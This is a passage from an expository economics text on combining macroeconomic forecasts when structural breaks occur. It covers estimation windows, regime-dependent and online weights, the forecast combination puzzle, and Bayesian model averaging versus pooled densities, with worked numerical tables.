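For the 59 forecasters of GDP growth whom Lee and Seregina selected, $\Sigma$ contains 1,770 different numbers, and the survey supplied only 95 quarters of data to estimate them. The ordinary estimate of $\Sigma$ from just the last 20 quarters has no inverse. Recent data are therefore too few to estimate all the weights freely, while older data may come from another regime.

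Bates and Granger's paper contains an example of weights going out of date. Besides the airline forecasts, they combined two simple forecasts of output in Britain's gas, electricity and water industries, one from a straight-line trend and one from an exponential trend. Hendry and Clements recalculated the errors for each year from 1950 to 1965. From 1961 onwards, output grew much faster than the straight line, and the exponential trend became the more accurate forecast. The table shows the total squared errors up to 1960 and from 1961 onwards. The last row uses weights inversely proportional to the squared errors up to 1960, which are 0.75 for the straight line and 0.25 for the exponential trend.

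| Sum of squared errors | 1950–60 | 1961–65 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend | 23 | 238 |
| Exponential trend | 71 | 14 |
| Equal weights | 33 | 77 |
| Weights learned by 1960 | 25 | 145 |

The learned weights beat equal weights in the years used to estimate them, but then did almost twice as badly. Equal weights were also far from ideal, since the exponential trend alone was much better after 1960. Hendry and Clements describe a general mechanism in which a method may have a good record only because no break has affected it yet, and estimation then gives it extra weight just before one does.

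Forecasters can also improve the individual forecasts instead of the weights. In these data, the best fixed combination gives the straight line a weight of 0.16, which nobody could have known in advance, and has a total squared error of 78.8 over the whole period. Correcting the exponential forecast each year by its average past error gives a total of 77.0 without any combining, and forecasting the change in output instead of its level gives 59.0. Castle, Clements and Hendry likewise recommend making each forecast more robust after a break, because they consider breaks the main cause of forecast failure and misspecified models fairly harmless when there are no breaks.

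### A few extreme observations

Weights based on squared errors react strongly to single quarters. Take again the two forecasters with uncorrelated errors, A with variance 1 and B with variance 4. In one crisis quarter, A misses by 12 points and B by 6. If the weights are inversely proportional to each forecaster's MSFE, this quarter shifts weight from A to B. That shift is a mistake if the quarter was a single shock, because A is still the better forecaster. If the quarter was the start of a new regime, the shift may be right, since the two variances may have reversed permanently.

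| Record used for the weights | Weight on A | Later variance after a single shock | Later variance after a lasting reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the crisis quarter | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.60 |
| 40 quarters, including the crisis quarter | 0.51 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| 8 quarters, including the crisis quarter | 0.30 | 2.06 | 0.85 |

With a 40-quarter record, one observation moves the weights almost to equality and cancels the evidence from the other 39 quarters. With an 8-quarter record, the weights move most of the way to those that suit the new regime. This works very well after a lasting reversal, but after a single shock it is much worse than equal weights, which give 1.25 in both cases. The data at that moment are the same in both cases, so all methods that learn weights from past performance, including Bayesian model averaging and forgetting factors, depend on an assumption about whether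 the change will last.

A measure of accuracy that is less sensitive to large errors reduces the distortion. If the forecaster replaces each MSFE with the square of the average absolute error, A's weight in the 40-quarter record is about 0.71 instead of 0.51. However, the weights also respond more slowly to a real change.

A single absurd forecast can also distort an equal-weights average, so Hendry and Clements suggest using the median or a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest forecasts. Armstrong's *Combining Forecasts* (2001) also recommends a trimmed mean when at least five methods are available. In a crisis, though, the extreme forecast may be the only correct one. In the earlier example of nine forecasts of 2 per cent and one correct forecast of −3, trimming one forecast at each end moves the average from 1.5 to 2, further from the outcome.

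### When pooling helps after a shift in the mean

These failures do not mean that breaks always hurt combinations. Hendry and Clements argue that breaks are one of the main reasons why pooling, another word for combining, works in practice. Their argument concerns what they call deterministic shifts, which are changes in the mean of a variable. (In the published version, Hendry and Clements (2004) call them location shifts.)

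A simple case shows how it works. Suppose growth, measured from its usual level, is the sum of two uncorrelated drivers and a disturbance:

$$y_t = x_t + z_t + e_t$$

Both drivers have variance 1 and the disturbance has variance 0.16. One forecaster uses only $x$ and another uses only $z$. Each knows the current value of the driver in the model, so each forecast's error is the omitted driver plus the disturbance. Then the mean of $z$ shifts. The model with $z$ includes the shift automatically, while the model with $x$ misses all of it. The formulas in *Pooling of Forecasts* give these MSFEs:

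| Shift in the mean of $z$ | Model with $x$ only | Model with $z$ only | Equal-weights average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.16 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 5.16 | 1.16 | 1.66 |

Only half of the shift enters the average's forecast error, so the mean squared error rises by only a quarter of the squared shift. Averaging also cancels part of the noise from the omitted drivers. The average therefore beats both models after a shift of 1. After a shift of more than about 1.4, the missed half adds more to the squared error than the noise reduction removes, and the model with $z$ is more accurate. But nobody knows beforehand which driver will shift. If the mean of $x$ shifts next time, the ranking of the models reverses, and over repeated episodes the average can beat both.

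The result holds only if the models leave out different things and the shift is in a driver that some of them include. If the shift is in the equation for growth itself, all the forecasts miss it. The shift must also not be too large compared with the ordinary noise, and the errors must not have the same sign, which depends on how the drivers are related.

Hendry and Clements simulated correlated drivers with a shift of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for $x$. When the correlation between the drivers is 0.75, the coefficient on $z$ in the model with $z$ includes part of the effect of $x$, so it is about 2.1 instead of 1. After the shift, this model's forecast is too high by roughly as much as the other model's is too low. The two biases almost cancel, and the average has an MSFE of 0.31, against 1.64 for the better model. When the correlation is −0.75, the coefficient on $z$ is close to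 zero and both forecasts are too low, so the average has a higher MSFE (1.94) than the better model (1.64).

The same simulations show how estimated weights can lose their advantage. With the positive correlation and no shift, Bates and Granger's weights had an MSFE of 0.27, against 0.29 for equal weights. After the shift, their MSFE was 0.34, against 0.31 for equal weights. With the negative correlation, however, the estimated weights had the lower MSFE, 1.49 against 1.94, so the results don't prove that equal weights are better in general.

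The jump in credit spreads in 2008 looks like a shift in a driver that some models included and others left out. Pooling should have helped most if some models had overreacted to the jump. But even Ng and Wright's model with credit spreads underestimated the fall in output, so averaging it with models that left out credit could not cancel the errors. In principle, merging the information in a single model would also have been better than pooling the forecasts. In the example, a single model with both drivers has an MSFE of only 0.16. Hendry and Clements expect such a model to do better when a driver shifts, but not when the equation for the target variable shifts.

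### How much old data to use

A forecaster who estimates a model or a set of weights must choose an estimation window, the stretch of past data to use. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it can be a mistake to discard all data from before a structural break, as is commonly advised. Including the earlier data biases the estimates but also makes them less noisy.

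The simplest case is a forecaster who predicts a variable with its average over the last $n$ observations. The mean changed $k$ observations ago, by $\lambda$ times the standard deviation of the disturbances. Pesaran and Pick (2011), in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, derive the MSFE, here as a multiple of the disturbance variance and for windows that reach back at least to the break:

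$$\text{MSFE} = 1 + \lambda^2\left(\frac{n-k}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{n}$$

The 1 is the next disturbance, which no method can avoid. The middle term is the squared bias, which grows with the share of old observations in the window. The last term is the noise in the estimated mean, which shrinks as the window grows.

The next table applies this formula to a break 10 observations ago in a sample of 100. The last column uses Pesaran and Pick's formula for the average of the forecasts from all 91 window lengths from 10 to 100 observations.

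| Size of the break ($\lambda$) | Last 10 | Last 15 | All 100 | Average of windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 1.82 | 1.57 |

A forecaster should use all the data after a small break, only a few of the old observations after a medium one, and almost none after a large one. Pesaran and Timmermann prove that old data are more useful if the break is small, if few observations have arrived since, or if the variance of the disturbances rose at the break. The last condition matters for 2008, when disturbances became much larger. Data from the calm period before the crisis were less relevant but more precise. Pesaran and Timmermann show in *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* that the direction of the break also matters in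 models that predict a variable from its own past. A break that makes movements last longer requires a different estimation window than one that makes them fade sooner.

No choice of estimation window could have fixed the forecasts in early 2009. Suppose the mean had fallen by one standard deviation two quarters earlier. A window of 100 quarters would then have an MSFE of 1.97, and even the best window, three quarters long, would have an MSFE of 1.44. Only a forecaster who knew the size and date of the break could have chosen that best window.

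In practice forecasters have to estimate both. Pesaran and Timmermann tested this on simulated samples of 100 observations. When a large break came at observation 75, the standard test placed it at observation 62 on average, so the forecaster kept too much old data. With small breaks it was better not to estimate the date. An alternative is cross-validation, which tries several windows on the latest observations and keeps the one with the smallest errors. If the test period is too long, it favours windows that worked in the past, and if it is too short, the ranking depends on chance. When there was no break, cross-validation and averaging across windows without a break test raised the MSFE by only 2 or 3 per cent.

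Averaging across windows, as Aastveit and colleagues did for the recovery, avoids the need to date the break. It gives recent data more weight because the latest observation is in every window and the oldest is only in the longest. In the example, the latest observation gets 2.6 per cent of the total weight and the oldest about 0.01 per cent. The table shows that averaging limits the harm from a bad choice of window. The average is never far from the best column for small breaks, but it adjusts much too slowly to a large one. When Pesaran and Pick made the competing method estimate the break date, averaging did better for breaks of up to 0.75 standard deviations and did worse for breaks of 1.

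They also tested the method on weekly returns of futures contracts on 20 share indices, with data up to 24 November 2008. Compared with using only the data after the last estimated break, averaging reduced the root mean squared error by about 3 per cent, and the difference was statistically significant for 40 to 45 per cent of the indices. But using all past data without averaging was almost as good, and the gap was not significant for any index. Most of the gain therefore came from ignoring the estimated break dates. Weekly returns are also so noisy that we can infer little from this test about forecasts of GDP.

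### Weights that change with the regime

If the best weights differ between calm and turbulent times, a forecaster can keep a set for each. Elliott and Timmermann (2005), in *Optimal Forecast Combination Under Regime Switching*, let the weights depend on a hidden state that switches between regimes. The forecaster has to infer the probability of each regime from the data. The method performed well in their tests, which combined survey forecasts with those of time-series models for a variety of macroeconomic variables. These tests predate the financial crisis.

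Forecasters A and B show how such a scheme reacts. Their error variances are 1 and 4 in the calm regime, and 4 and 1 in the turbulent regime. If the probability of turbulence next quarter is $p$, the best weight on A is $0.8 - 0.6p$. If $p$ is 5 per cent, A's weight is 0.77. A then misses by 4 points and B by 1. With normal errors, this outcome is about 280 times as likely in the turbulent regime as in the calm one, so the probability that the economy is now in the turbulent regime rises to 94 per cent. If turbulence has an 80 per cent chance of lasting another quarter and a calm quarter has a 5 per cent chance of turning turbulent, A's weight for the next quarter falls to 0.35.

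The weights can respond this quickly to one quarter of data only because the forecaster already knows what the turbulent regime looks like, which requires earlier episodes of the same kind. Forecasters in 2007 had seen recessions, but none since the Second World War with such a severe financial crisis. Shared errors are a further difficulty. If both forecasters miss by 6 points in the same direction, the outcome is equally likely in both regimes, so neither the probability of turbulence nor the weights change.

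Lee and Seregina instead search for the dates of past breaks. They split the forecasters' errors into a shared part and individual parts, and allow both to change at each break. To keep the individual parts manageable, they use the graphical LASSO, a technique that sets most of the links between forecasters to zero. They still use data from before a break, but give it a smaller weight, chosen by cross-validation. In the ECB survey from 1999 to early 2023, this method was always among the statistically best for GDP growth and inflation. For unemployment, which had no strong breaks in the euro area, a version that does not allow for breaks did better.

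These results are weaker evidence about 2008 than the long sample suggests. Lee and Seregina trained the weights on windows of 20, 30, 40 or 50 quarters. With the two longer windows, the first evaluated forecasts date from mid-2009 or later, after the collapse in output, and every evaluation period includes the pandemic. They also kept forecasters who had missed up to 45 per cent of the survey rounds and filled the gaps with an algorithm, so some of the forecasts they combined were never submitted by any forecaster. The method handles only breaks that have already happened, and Lee and Seregina note that breaks near the end of a sample are difficult to detect. A forecaster using it in the autumn of 2008 would have had to wait for more data before the weights could change.

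## Did a plain average hold up better than estimated weights?

Even before the crisis, the plain average of point forecasts often beat estimated weights on new data. Clemen found this pattern in 1989 in a review of more than 200 studies, and Stock and Watson named it the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. It is a puzzle because a forecaster who estimates weights is free to choose equal ones, so in theory the best weights are at least as good as the average. During the crisis, the models also made large shared errors, and their relative accuracy shifted.

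### The cost of estimating weights

The standard explanation is estimation error. With two forecasts and a weight of $w$ on the first, the combined error is $e_2 - w(e_2 - e_1)$. Finding the best weight in past data therefore amounts to regressing $e_2$ on the difference between the two errors. The estimate is noisy, and the noise makes later forecasts worse. For $N$ unbiased forecasts, $T$ past quarters, and normal errors that are independent over time, the expected MSFE is

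$$V^* \times \frac{T-1}{T-N}$$

where $V^*$ is the MSFE with the best weights. The table shows by how many per cent estimation raises the MSFE above $V^*$.

| Forecasts combined | 40 quarters of data | 80 quarters of data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | 13 |
| 30 | 290 | 58 |

The plain average avoids estimation error, but its MSFE is above $V^*$ unless equal weights happen to be best. Estimated weights do better only if estimation error raises the MSFE above $V^*$ by less than equal weighting does. If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 4, four quarters of data are enough for estimated weights to beat the plain average. If the variances are 1 and 1.2, the best weights are 0.55 and 0.45, which lower the MSFE only from 0.550 to 0.545, and estimated weights need 122 quarters of data to beat the plain average.

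Shared errors make the weights harder to estimate. If both forecasts also have a common error with variance 6, the best weights and the possible gain stay the same. But the break-even point rises from 4 to 18 quarters in the first case and from 122 to 1,442 quarters (about 360 years) in the second.

This explanation applies most strongly to weights that use all the correlations between forecasts. Weights inversely proportional to each forecast's MSFE ignore those correlations and are much less noisy, but they seldom beat the average by much, because forecasters in a survey tend to be about equally accurate. The formula assumes that the best weights never change, so a longer record doesn't help if a structural break changes them every ten years.

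### The ECB survey

The best-known test on survey data is by Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*. They used the ECB's survey of professional forecasters, which began in 1999, so they had fewer than 60 quarters of data. They compared the plain average with five kinds of combination:

- trimmed means
- weights based on past performance
- least-squares estimates of the best weights
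- principal components, which summarise the panel by a few common movements
- Bayesian shrinkage, which pulls estimated weights towards a starting value such as equality

Only a few of these schemes beat the plain average for GDP growth and unemployment, though the evidence of improvement was stronger for inflation. But a researcher who tries many methods will probably find one that does better by luck. If 20 independent methods have no real advantage and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking significantly better, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Genre and colleagues adjusted for this with White's reality check, which compares the best method's margin with what the luckiest of many useless methods would achieve. After the adjustment, they warned against assuming that any of the gains, including those for inflation, would last.

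Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone (2012), in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, were more optimistic about estimating weights for the same survey. They estimated the weights that minimise the MSFE for GDP and inflation, and concluded that this is workable even with many forecasters if the weights are positive and sum to one.

The restriction matters because unrestricted weights are often negative. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) trace negative weights to high positive correlations between forecasts. If the errors of two forecasts have standard deviations of 1 and 2, the weaker forecast gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights are 1.33 and −0.33, as in the earlier example of two forecasters whose accuracy reverses. Banning negative weights changes them to 1 and 0, which raises the error variance from 0.80 to 1 before the reversal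 but lowers it from 5.80 to 4 afterwards. Equal weights give a variance of 2.05 both before and after, so they are still much safer if a reversal is likely.

### Simulated breaks and shocks

Survey data cannot show why a method failed, because nobody knows what process generated the errors. Zhao (2015), in *The Robustness of Forecast Combination in Unstable Environments*, therefore simulated forecasters whose errors have three known parts: a shared shock, a personal bias and personal noise. Each simulation had 5 or 30 forecasters and used the first 60 of its 300 periods as training data.

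The next table shows results for 30 forecasters whose biases change once, halfway through. The figures are MSFEs relative to the plain average, so a figure below 1 means the method beat the average. Methods that need a window for measuring performance use 24 periods.

| Method | Large biases, little noise | Small biases, much noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weights inversely proportional to MSFE | 0.95 | 1.00 |
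| Average of forecasters who usually beat the plain average | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Sancetta's method, which gives every forecaster a minimum weight | 0.89 | 1.01 |
| AFTER, which multiplies weights up or down after each error | 1.00 | 3.17 |
| Last period's best forecaster only | 1.23 | 3.84 |

Several methods beat the plain average despite the break when forecasters differ in lasting ways. When noise dominates, the more aggressive methods overweight forecasters who were merely lucky and do much worse than the average. Inverse-MSFE weights carry little risk in either case, but they improve on the average by at most 5 per cent.

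The break hurt the aggressive methods most. In the case with large biases, the relative MSFE of a version of AFTER designed to resist outliers rose by more than 30 per cent just after the break, compared with 4 per cent for inverse-MSFE weights. By the end of the simulation, 120 periods later (30 years of quarterly data), it was still 10 per cent above its level before the break. A shorter window helped little, because AFTER builds each set of weights on the previous one and so retains old evidence. Zhao suggests resetting the weights to equality from time to time.

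Another set of simulations added occasional large shocks that hit every forecaster at once, as in 2008. Only the inverse-MSFE weights beat the average in every variant, by a few per cent. A shared shock adds the same amount to every method's MSFE, which moves all the ratios towards 1, so some of the worst methods seemed to improve when such shocks were frequent and large. A ratio near 1 in a crisis sample may therefore only mean that the weights made little difference to a very large error.

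These simulations probably exaggerate the losses from concentrating weight on a few forecasters. Apart from the shared shock, the simulated errors are independent, so averaging 30 of them removes nearly all the individual noise. Real forecasters' errors are correlated, so averaging them removes less.

### Discarding poor forecasts

Much of the gain from performance weights may come from giving very little weight to bad forecasts. For example, one combination in Hubrich and Skudelny's *Forecast combination for euro area inflation* (2016) contained six models. For core inflation a year ahead, two of them, both VARs, had root mean squared errors about 1.8 and 1.9 times that of a simple benchmark that predicts inflation from its own past. Equal weights gave each VAR a sixth of the total. If the other four models were as accurate as the benchmark, inverse-MSFE weights would give the two VARs only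 6 or 7 per cent each.

A forecaster can get much the same result by removing the bad models and averaging the rest. When Hubrich and Skudelny replaced the two VARs with a better univariate model, core inflation forecasts improved, and the plain average improved most. Which models to remove depends on the variable, though. Before the crisis, one of the discarded VARs had produced the most accurate year-ahead forecasts of headline inflation, which includes food and energy.

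In Zhao's results, shown in the table above, averaging only selected forecasters reduced the MSFE by 15 per cent when biases were large and lasting, but raised it by 38 per cent when differences in past accuracy were mostly noise. With small biases, a longer window of 60 periods cut the increase to 2 per cent. A long record makes it easier to identify persistently poor forecasters, but it also delays the response to a break.

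Trimmed means and medians ignore past records and instead remove whichever forecasts are currently extreme. In late 2008 they could hardly have helped, because the mean and median forecasts of US growth were almost the same.

### Weights that learn online

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem, called prediction with expert advice. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) applies methods from this field to US quarterly GDP growth. The simplest, Follow-the-Leader, puts all the weight on the model with the smallest total loss so far. Hedge spreads the weight over all the models, and a model's share falls exponentially as its losses accumulate. AdaHedge is a version of Hedge that automatically adjusts how fast the weights respond to losses.

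Regret is the gap between the forecaster's total loss and that of the best single model in hindsight. Ballarin and colleagues prove upper limits on expected regret that grow only with the logarithm of the number of models. Going from 10 models to 100 doubles the logarithm, whereas estimating least-squares weights for 100 models requires more than 100 quarters of data. The limits also depend on the best model's lead over the runner-up, since a narrow lead is hard to detect.

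A method with low regret can still do worse than the plain average. If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.2, Follow-the-Leader eventually settles on the better one and has an MSFE of 1, while the average of the two has an MSFE of 0.55. The theory also assumes that each model's expected loss stays the same over time, which is false when a break makes the best model the worst.

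Ballarin and colleagues combined forecasts from many versions of an echo state network, a neural network whose internal connections are random and stay fixed, using 33 monthly and daily economic and financial series as inputs. Combining the networks with Follow-the-Leader or AdaHedge gave substantially lower mean squared forecast errors than individual networks and conventional combinations. The largest reduction they report, 54 per cent, is relative to forecasting GDP growth by its past average, not to equal weights.

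This seems to contradict Zhao's results, in which picking a single forecaster was usually the worst choice. The results probably differ because the forecasts do. Versions of one kind of model with the same inputs are likely to make similar errors, so averaging them removes little noise and choosing one of them loses little accuracy. Survey forecasters are more varied, so the result may not carry over to them.

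### Correcting the average instead of the weights

All these methods change the weights. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, keep equal weights and use the average's last error to adjust its next forecast. If $\hat{y}_t$ is the average forecast for quarter $t$ and $y_t$ the outcome, the corrected forecast is

$$\hat{y}^{\,c}_{t+1} = \hat{y}_{t+1} + 0.5\,(y_t - \hat{y}_t)$$

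The forecaster adds half of last quarter's error to the average, so if the average was 2 points too low, this quarter's forecast goes up by 1 point. If the correlation between one error and the next is $a$, the correction multiplies the error variance by $1.25 - a$, so it helps only when errors persist enough for $a$ to exceed 0.25. In Bates and Granger's airline data, $a$ is about 0.54, which implies a reduction of 29 per cent. The actual MSFE fell by 31 per cent, from 150 to 103. Combining the two forecasts had reduced it by only 20 per cent, from 188 for the better forecast to 150.

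The correction can make forecasts worse if this persistence falls. Liu and Vasnev simulated two forecasts whose errors had autocorrelations of 0.8 and 0.6 for 60 periods, then 0.2 and 0.1 for the next 60. After the break, a fixed correction raised the MSFE 11 per cent above that of the uncorrected average. Estimating the correction factor from all past data raised it by 21 per cent, and by 35 per cent in the first 12 periods after the break, because the estimate still reflected the old persistence. When persistence rose instead, the fixed correction cut the MSFE by 45 per cent and the estimated one by 38 per cent.

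Liu and Vasnev also tested the correction on the US SPF, using first-release data. The next table shows root mean squared errors relative to the uncorrected average, for forecasts one quarter ahead from 2000 to 2008. The first column of figures assumes that forecasters know the latest error, although the current quarter's outcome is not yet available when they submit a forecast for the next quarter. The second column replaces the missing outcome with the panel's own estimate, and the last uses the most recent error that forecasters could have known.

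| Variable | Latest error known | Panel's estimate used | Last published error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GDP | 0.91 | 1.08 | 1.19 |
| Industrial production | 0.84 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Consumer prices | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |

When the correction uses only information available at the time, the gains almost disappear, and GDP forecasts get considerably worse. Inflation forecasts get worse in every column. Liu and Vasnev call this period "before GFC" (global financial crisis), but it includes the last quarter of 2008, when inflation turned sharply negative after a quarter of rapid price rises. A correction that carries forward half of the last error handles such a reversal badly.

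Unemployment in 2009 was different. Liu and Vasnev do not report that year separately, but with the panel's estimate in place of the missing outcome, the ratio is 0.99 for 2000–2008, 1.06 for 2010–2019 and 0.94 for 2000–2019 as a whole. The ratio for the whole period must lie between the lowest and highest ratios of its parts, so the ratio for 2009 must have been below 0.94. Such a correction helps when forecasters keep underestimating unemployment as it rises, as they did that year, but nobody could have known in advance that the errors would persist.

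The benefit also shrinks at longer horizons. For GDP from 1969 to 2025, excluding the pandemic, the best fixed correction reduced the root mean squared error by 15 per cent one quarter ahead but by only 1 per cent four quarters ahead, even when the latest error was known. Unemployment jumped and then fell back quickly during the pandemic, and including those quarters turns a 14 per cent gain into a 16 per cent loss.

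Liu and Vasnev argue that persistent errors also help explain the puzzle, because ordinary regression estimates weights inefficiently when errors are correlated over time. They tested this on six regular SPF forecasters of unemployment, evaluated from 2006 to 2019:

| Combination | MSFE |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.156 |
| Estimated weights | 0.161 |
| Plain average, corrected | 0.080 |
| Estimated weights, corrected | 0.092 |
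| Weights and correction estimated together | 0.083 |

When both are corrected, the plain average still beats the estimated weights. The correction widens its lead from 3 to 14 per cent, and estimating everything together brings it back to 3. Liu and Vasnev say the puzzle is partly resolved because the corrected weights easily beat the uncorrected average, but the fair comparison is with the corrected average. These corrections assume that the latest error is known, so a forecaster at the time could not have used them to halve the MSFE.

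### Where estimated weights have the better case

The best evidence for estimated weights comes from forecasts of core inflation six months to a year ahead. Hubrich and Skudelny combined five models of euro-area inflation, weighting each in inverse proportion to its mean squared forecast error over the previous two years, with recent errors counting more. The table shows root mean squared errors relative to the univariate benchmark for forecasts from February 2002 to June 2014.

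| Forecast | Plain average | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Core inflation, 6 months ahead | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Core inflation, 12 months ahead | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Headline inflation, 6 months ahead | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Headline inflation, 12 months ahead | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The performance weights were significantly better than the plain average in all four cases, but the gain was large enough to matter only for core inflation a year ahead, where it was about 6 per cent. The gain was similar before mid-2007 and after early 2010, so it did not depend on the crisis. The models differed more in accuracy for core inflation than for headline inflation, where volatile food and energy prices made all of them less accurate. In 2008 every model was late in predicting both the rise and the fall in headline inflation, so no set of weights could have removed the delay.

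Hubrich and Skudelny chose the five models partly because they had performed best in the same data, which a forecaster in 2002 could not have known. This choice makes both the plain average and the estimated weights look better against the benchmark, though it may not bias the comparison between them.

For output and unemployment, the best case for estimated weights comes from Zhao's test on the SPF. Zhao sorted the forecasters into five groups by their accuracy over the last 20 quarters, averaged the forecasts within each group, and estimated weights only for the five group averages. This reduces the accuracy lost to estimating weights, as the first table in this section shows by comparing 5 forecasts with 30. The test used only information available at the time, and its later sample runs from 2000 to 2019, with the first five years reserved for training.

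One quarter ahead, this approach brought significant gains over the plain average for GDP growth, unemployment and two measures of inflation. Moderate gains remained at longer horizons for GDP growth and unemployment. Without the grouping, the MSFE was 9.1 per cent higher on average. Zhao's earlier study with Lahiri and Peng had applied many of the same methods to individual SPF forecasters, with only modest gains.

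Zhao designed the grouping after seeing those disappointing results and tested it on the same survey, so some of the improvement may be luck. Even so, a forecaster with a large panel has good reason to try a few groups before estimating dozens of separate weights. For output growth a year ahead, the plain average is still the safer choice, because gains at that horizon are modest and the weights are hard to estimate. For core inflation, where some models are persistently poor, weighting models by performance or choosing them carefully can do better.

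## Could weights based on past performance react in time?

Methods that weight density forecasts by past performance usually measure it with the log score. They differ mainly in how much old evidence they keep. If they keep all of it, a model that has scored slightly worse for years enters a crisis with almost no weight. Discarding old evidence lets the weights move faster, but it also makes them react to noise in the scores.

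### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data so far. Suppose a forecaster has two models, A and B, and gives A a probability of $w_{t-1}$ before seeing the outcome for quarter $t$. A gave that outcome a density of $a_t$, and B gave it a density of $b_t$. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of A is

$$w_t = \frac{w_{t-1}\,a_t}{w_{t-1}\,a_t + (1-w_{t-1})\,b_t}$$

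If A starts with a weight of 0.5 and the densities are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for the other model, A's weight rises to 0.15/0.20 = 0.75. The next forecast is a linear pool with weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

The rule is easier to understand in terms of odds. Dividing A's new probability by B's gives

$$\frac{w_t}{1-w_t} = \frac{w_{t-1}}{1-w_{t-1}} \times \frac{a_t}{b_t}$$

Each quarter multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two densities. If the forecaster starts with equal weights and takes logarithms, the result after $T$ quarters is

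$$\log\frac{w_T}{1-w_T} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\log a_t - \log b_t\right)$$

The right-hand side is A's total log score minus B's, so the weights depend only on this difference. If A leads by 1 point, its weight is 0.73. The weight rises to 0.95 with a lead of 3 points and 0.993 with a lead of 5.

This is why BMA ends up on a single model. If A scores better on average, however slightly, its total lead keeps growing and its weight approaches one. This happens even if A is wrong, as long as it is less wrong than B. Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2014), in *Dynamic Prediction Pools*, trace the problem to BMA's assumption that one of the models is correct and the forecaster just doesn't know which. A BMA weight of 0.99 therefore means that A is very probably the better of the two, but a mixture with 99 per cent of A may not forecast best.

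Suppose model A beats model B by 0.2 log points a quarter for 24 calm quarters. Its lead grows to 4.8 points, which leaves B with a weight of about 0.008. If B then wins by 1.0 a quarter once a crisis begins, A's lead shrinks to 3.8, 2.8, 1.8 and 0.8. B's weight doesn't pass one half until the fifth quarter, by which time the Great Recession, which lasted six quarters, would have been nearly over.

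### Static pools

A forecaster who doubts that any model is true can look for the mixture that would have forecast best. A static pool assumes one fixed weight $w$ and chooses it to maximise the total log score of the combined forecast:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\left[w\,a_t + (1-w)\,b_t\right]$$

*Combining Density Forecasts* (Hall and Mitchell, 2007) proposed the static pool, and *Optimal Prediction Pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2009) worked out its properties. Bayesian model averaging adds up each model's log scores separately and compares the totals. The static pool mixes the densities before taking logarithms, so it gives credit to a model that does well when the others do badly.

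In this example, model A makes precise forecasts in calm quarters but gives a crisis almost no probability, while model B's forecasts are always vague. Four in five quarters are calm. The table shows the density each forecast assigns to the outcome.

| Forecast | Calm quarter | Stressed quarter | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.02 | −1.52 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
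| Equal weights | 0.30 | 0.11 | −1.40 |
| Static pool (0.69 on A) | 0.34 | 0.08 | −1.38 |

After 100 quarters, 20 of them stressed, the BMA odds in favour of A are 12,000 to 1, so BMA scores about as well as A alone. Both pools do much better, because including B prevents very low scores in stressed quarters. Equal weights provide most of this improvement without any estimation.

Geweke and Amisano found the same pattern in daily returns on the S&P 500 share index from late 1976 to 2005. Models that were clearly inferior on their own received positive weights in the best pools, and these pools scored substantially better than their best member. They also proved that a model with a positive weight in a pool can lose it when the forecaster removes another model. A model's weight therefore measures what it adds to the other models in the pool, rather than how well it forecasts alone.

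In their two-model examples, it made almost no difference whether they chose the weights with hindsight or recomputed them from past data alone. But they had 7,324 daily observations, and thirty years of quarterly data contain only 120. With so few observations, static weights swing widely at first and respond slowly later. After one quarter, the weights that would have performed best so far put everything on the model that forecast that quarter better. Another quarter of data after 25 years barely changes the weights, even if it is the first quarter of a crisis.

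### Forgetting and switching

The simplest way to speed up BMA is a forgetting factor $\alpha$, a number just below one that shrinks A's accumulated lead $L$ before each new quarter's evidence arrives:

$$L_t = \alpha L_{t-1} + \left(\log a_t - \log b_t\right)$$

With a factor of 0.9, year-old evidence counts for 66 per cent of its original value and five-year-old evidence for 12 per cent. If A outscores B by 0.2 every quarter, its lead can never exceed 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 points, so its weight stays below 0.88. In the earlier example, the lead after 24 calm quarters is 1.84 instead of 4.8, and B still has a weight of 0.14. The first crisis quarter raises this to 0.34 and the second to 0.60, so B's weight passes one half after two quarters instead of five. Dynamic model averaging applies the same discounting to models whose coefficients also drift.

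Another approach lets the true model change. In Waggoner and Zha's *Confronting Model Misspecification in Macroeconomics* (2012), as Del Negro and colleagues describe it, the economy switches between hidden states, and a different model generates the data in each. The forecaster works out the probability of each state and uses it as the weight on that state's model. Because a switch is always possible, no model's weight can fall to zero.

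The next table compares these methods in the A and B example. For switching, each state has an assumed 90 per cent chance of lasting another quarter. The last two columns show how many log points each method loses compared with the better model, which is A in the 24 calm quarters and B in the first five crisis quarters.

| Method | B's weight before the crisis | Crisis quarters until B passes one half | Points lost in the calm | Points lost in the crisis |
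|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.008 | 5 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Static pool | 0 | 6 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.14 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
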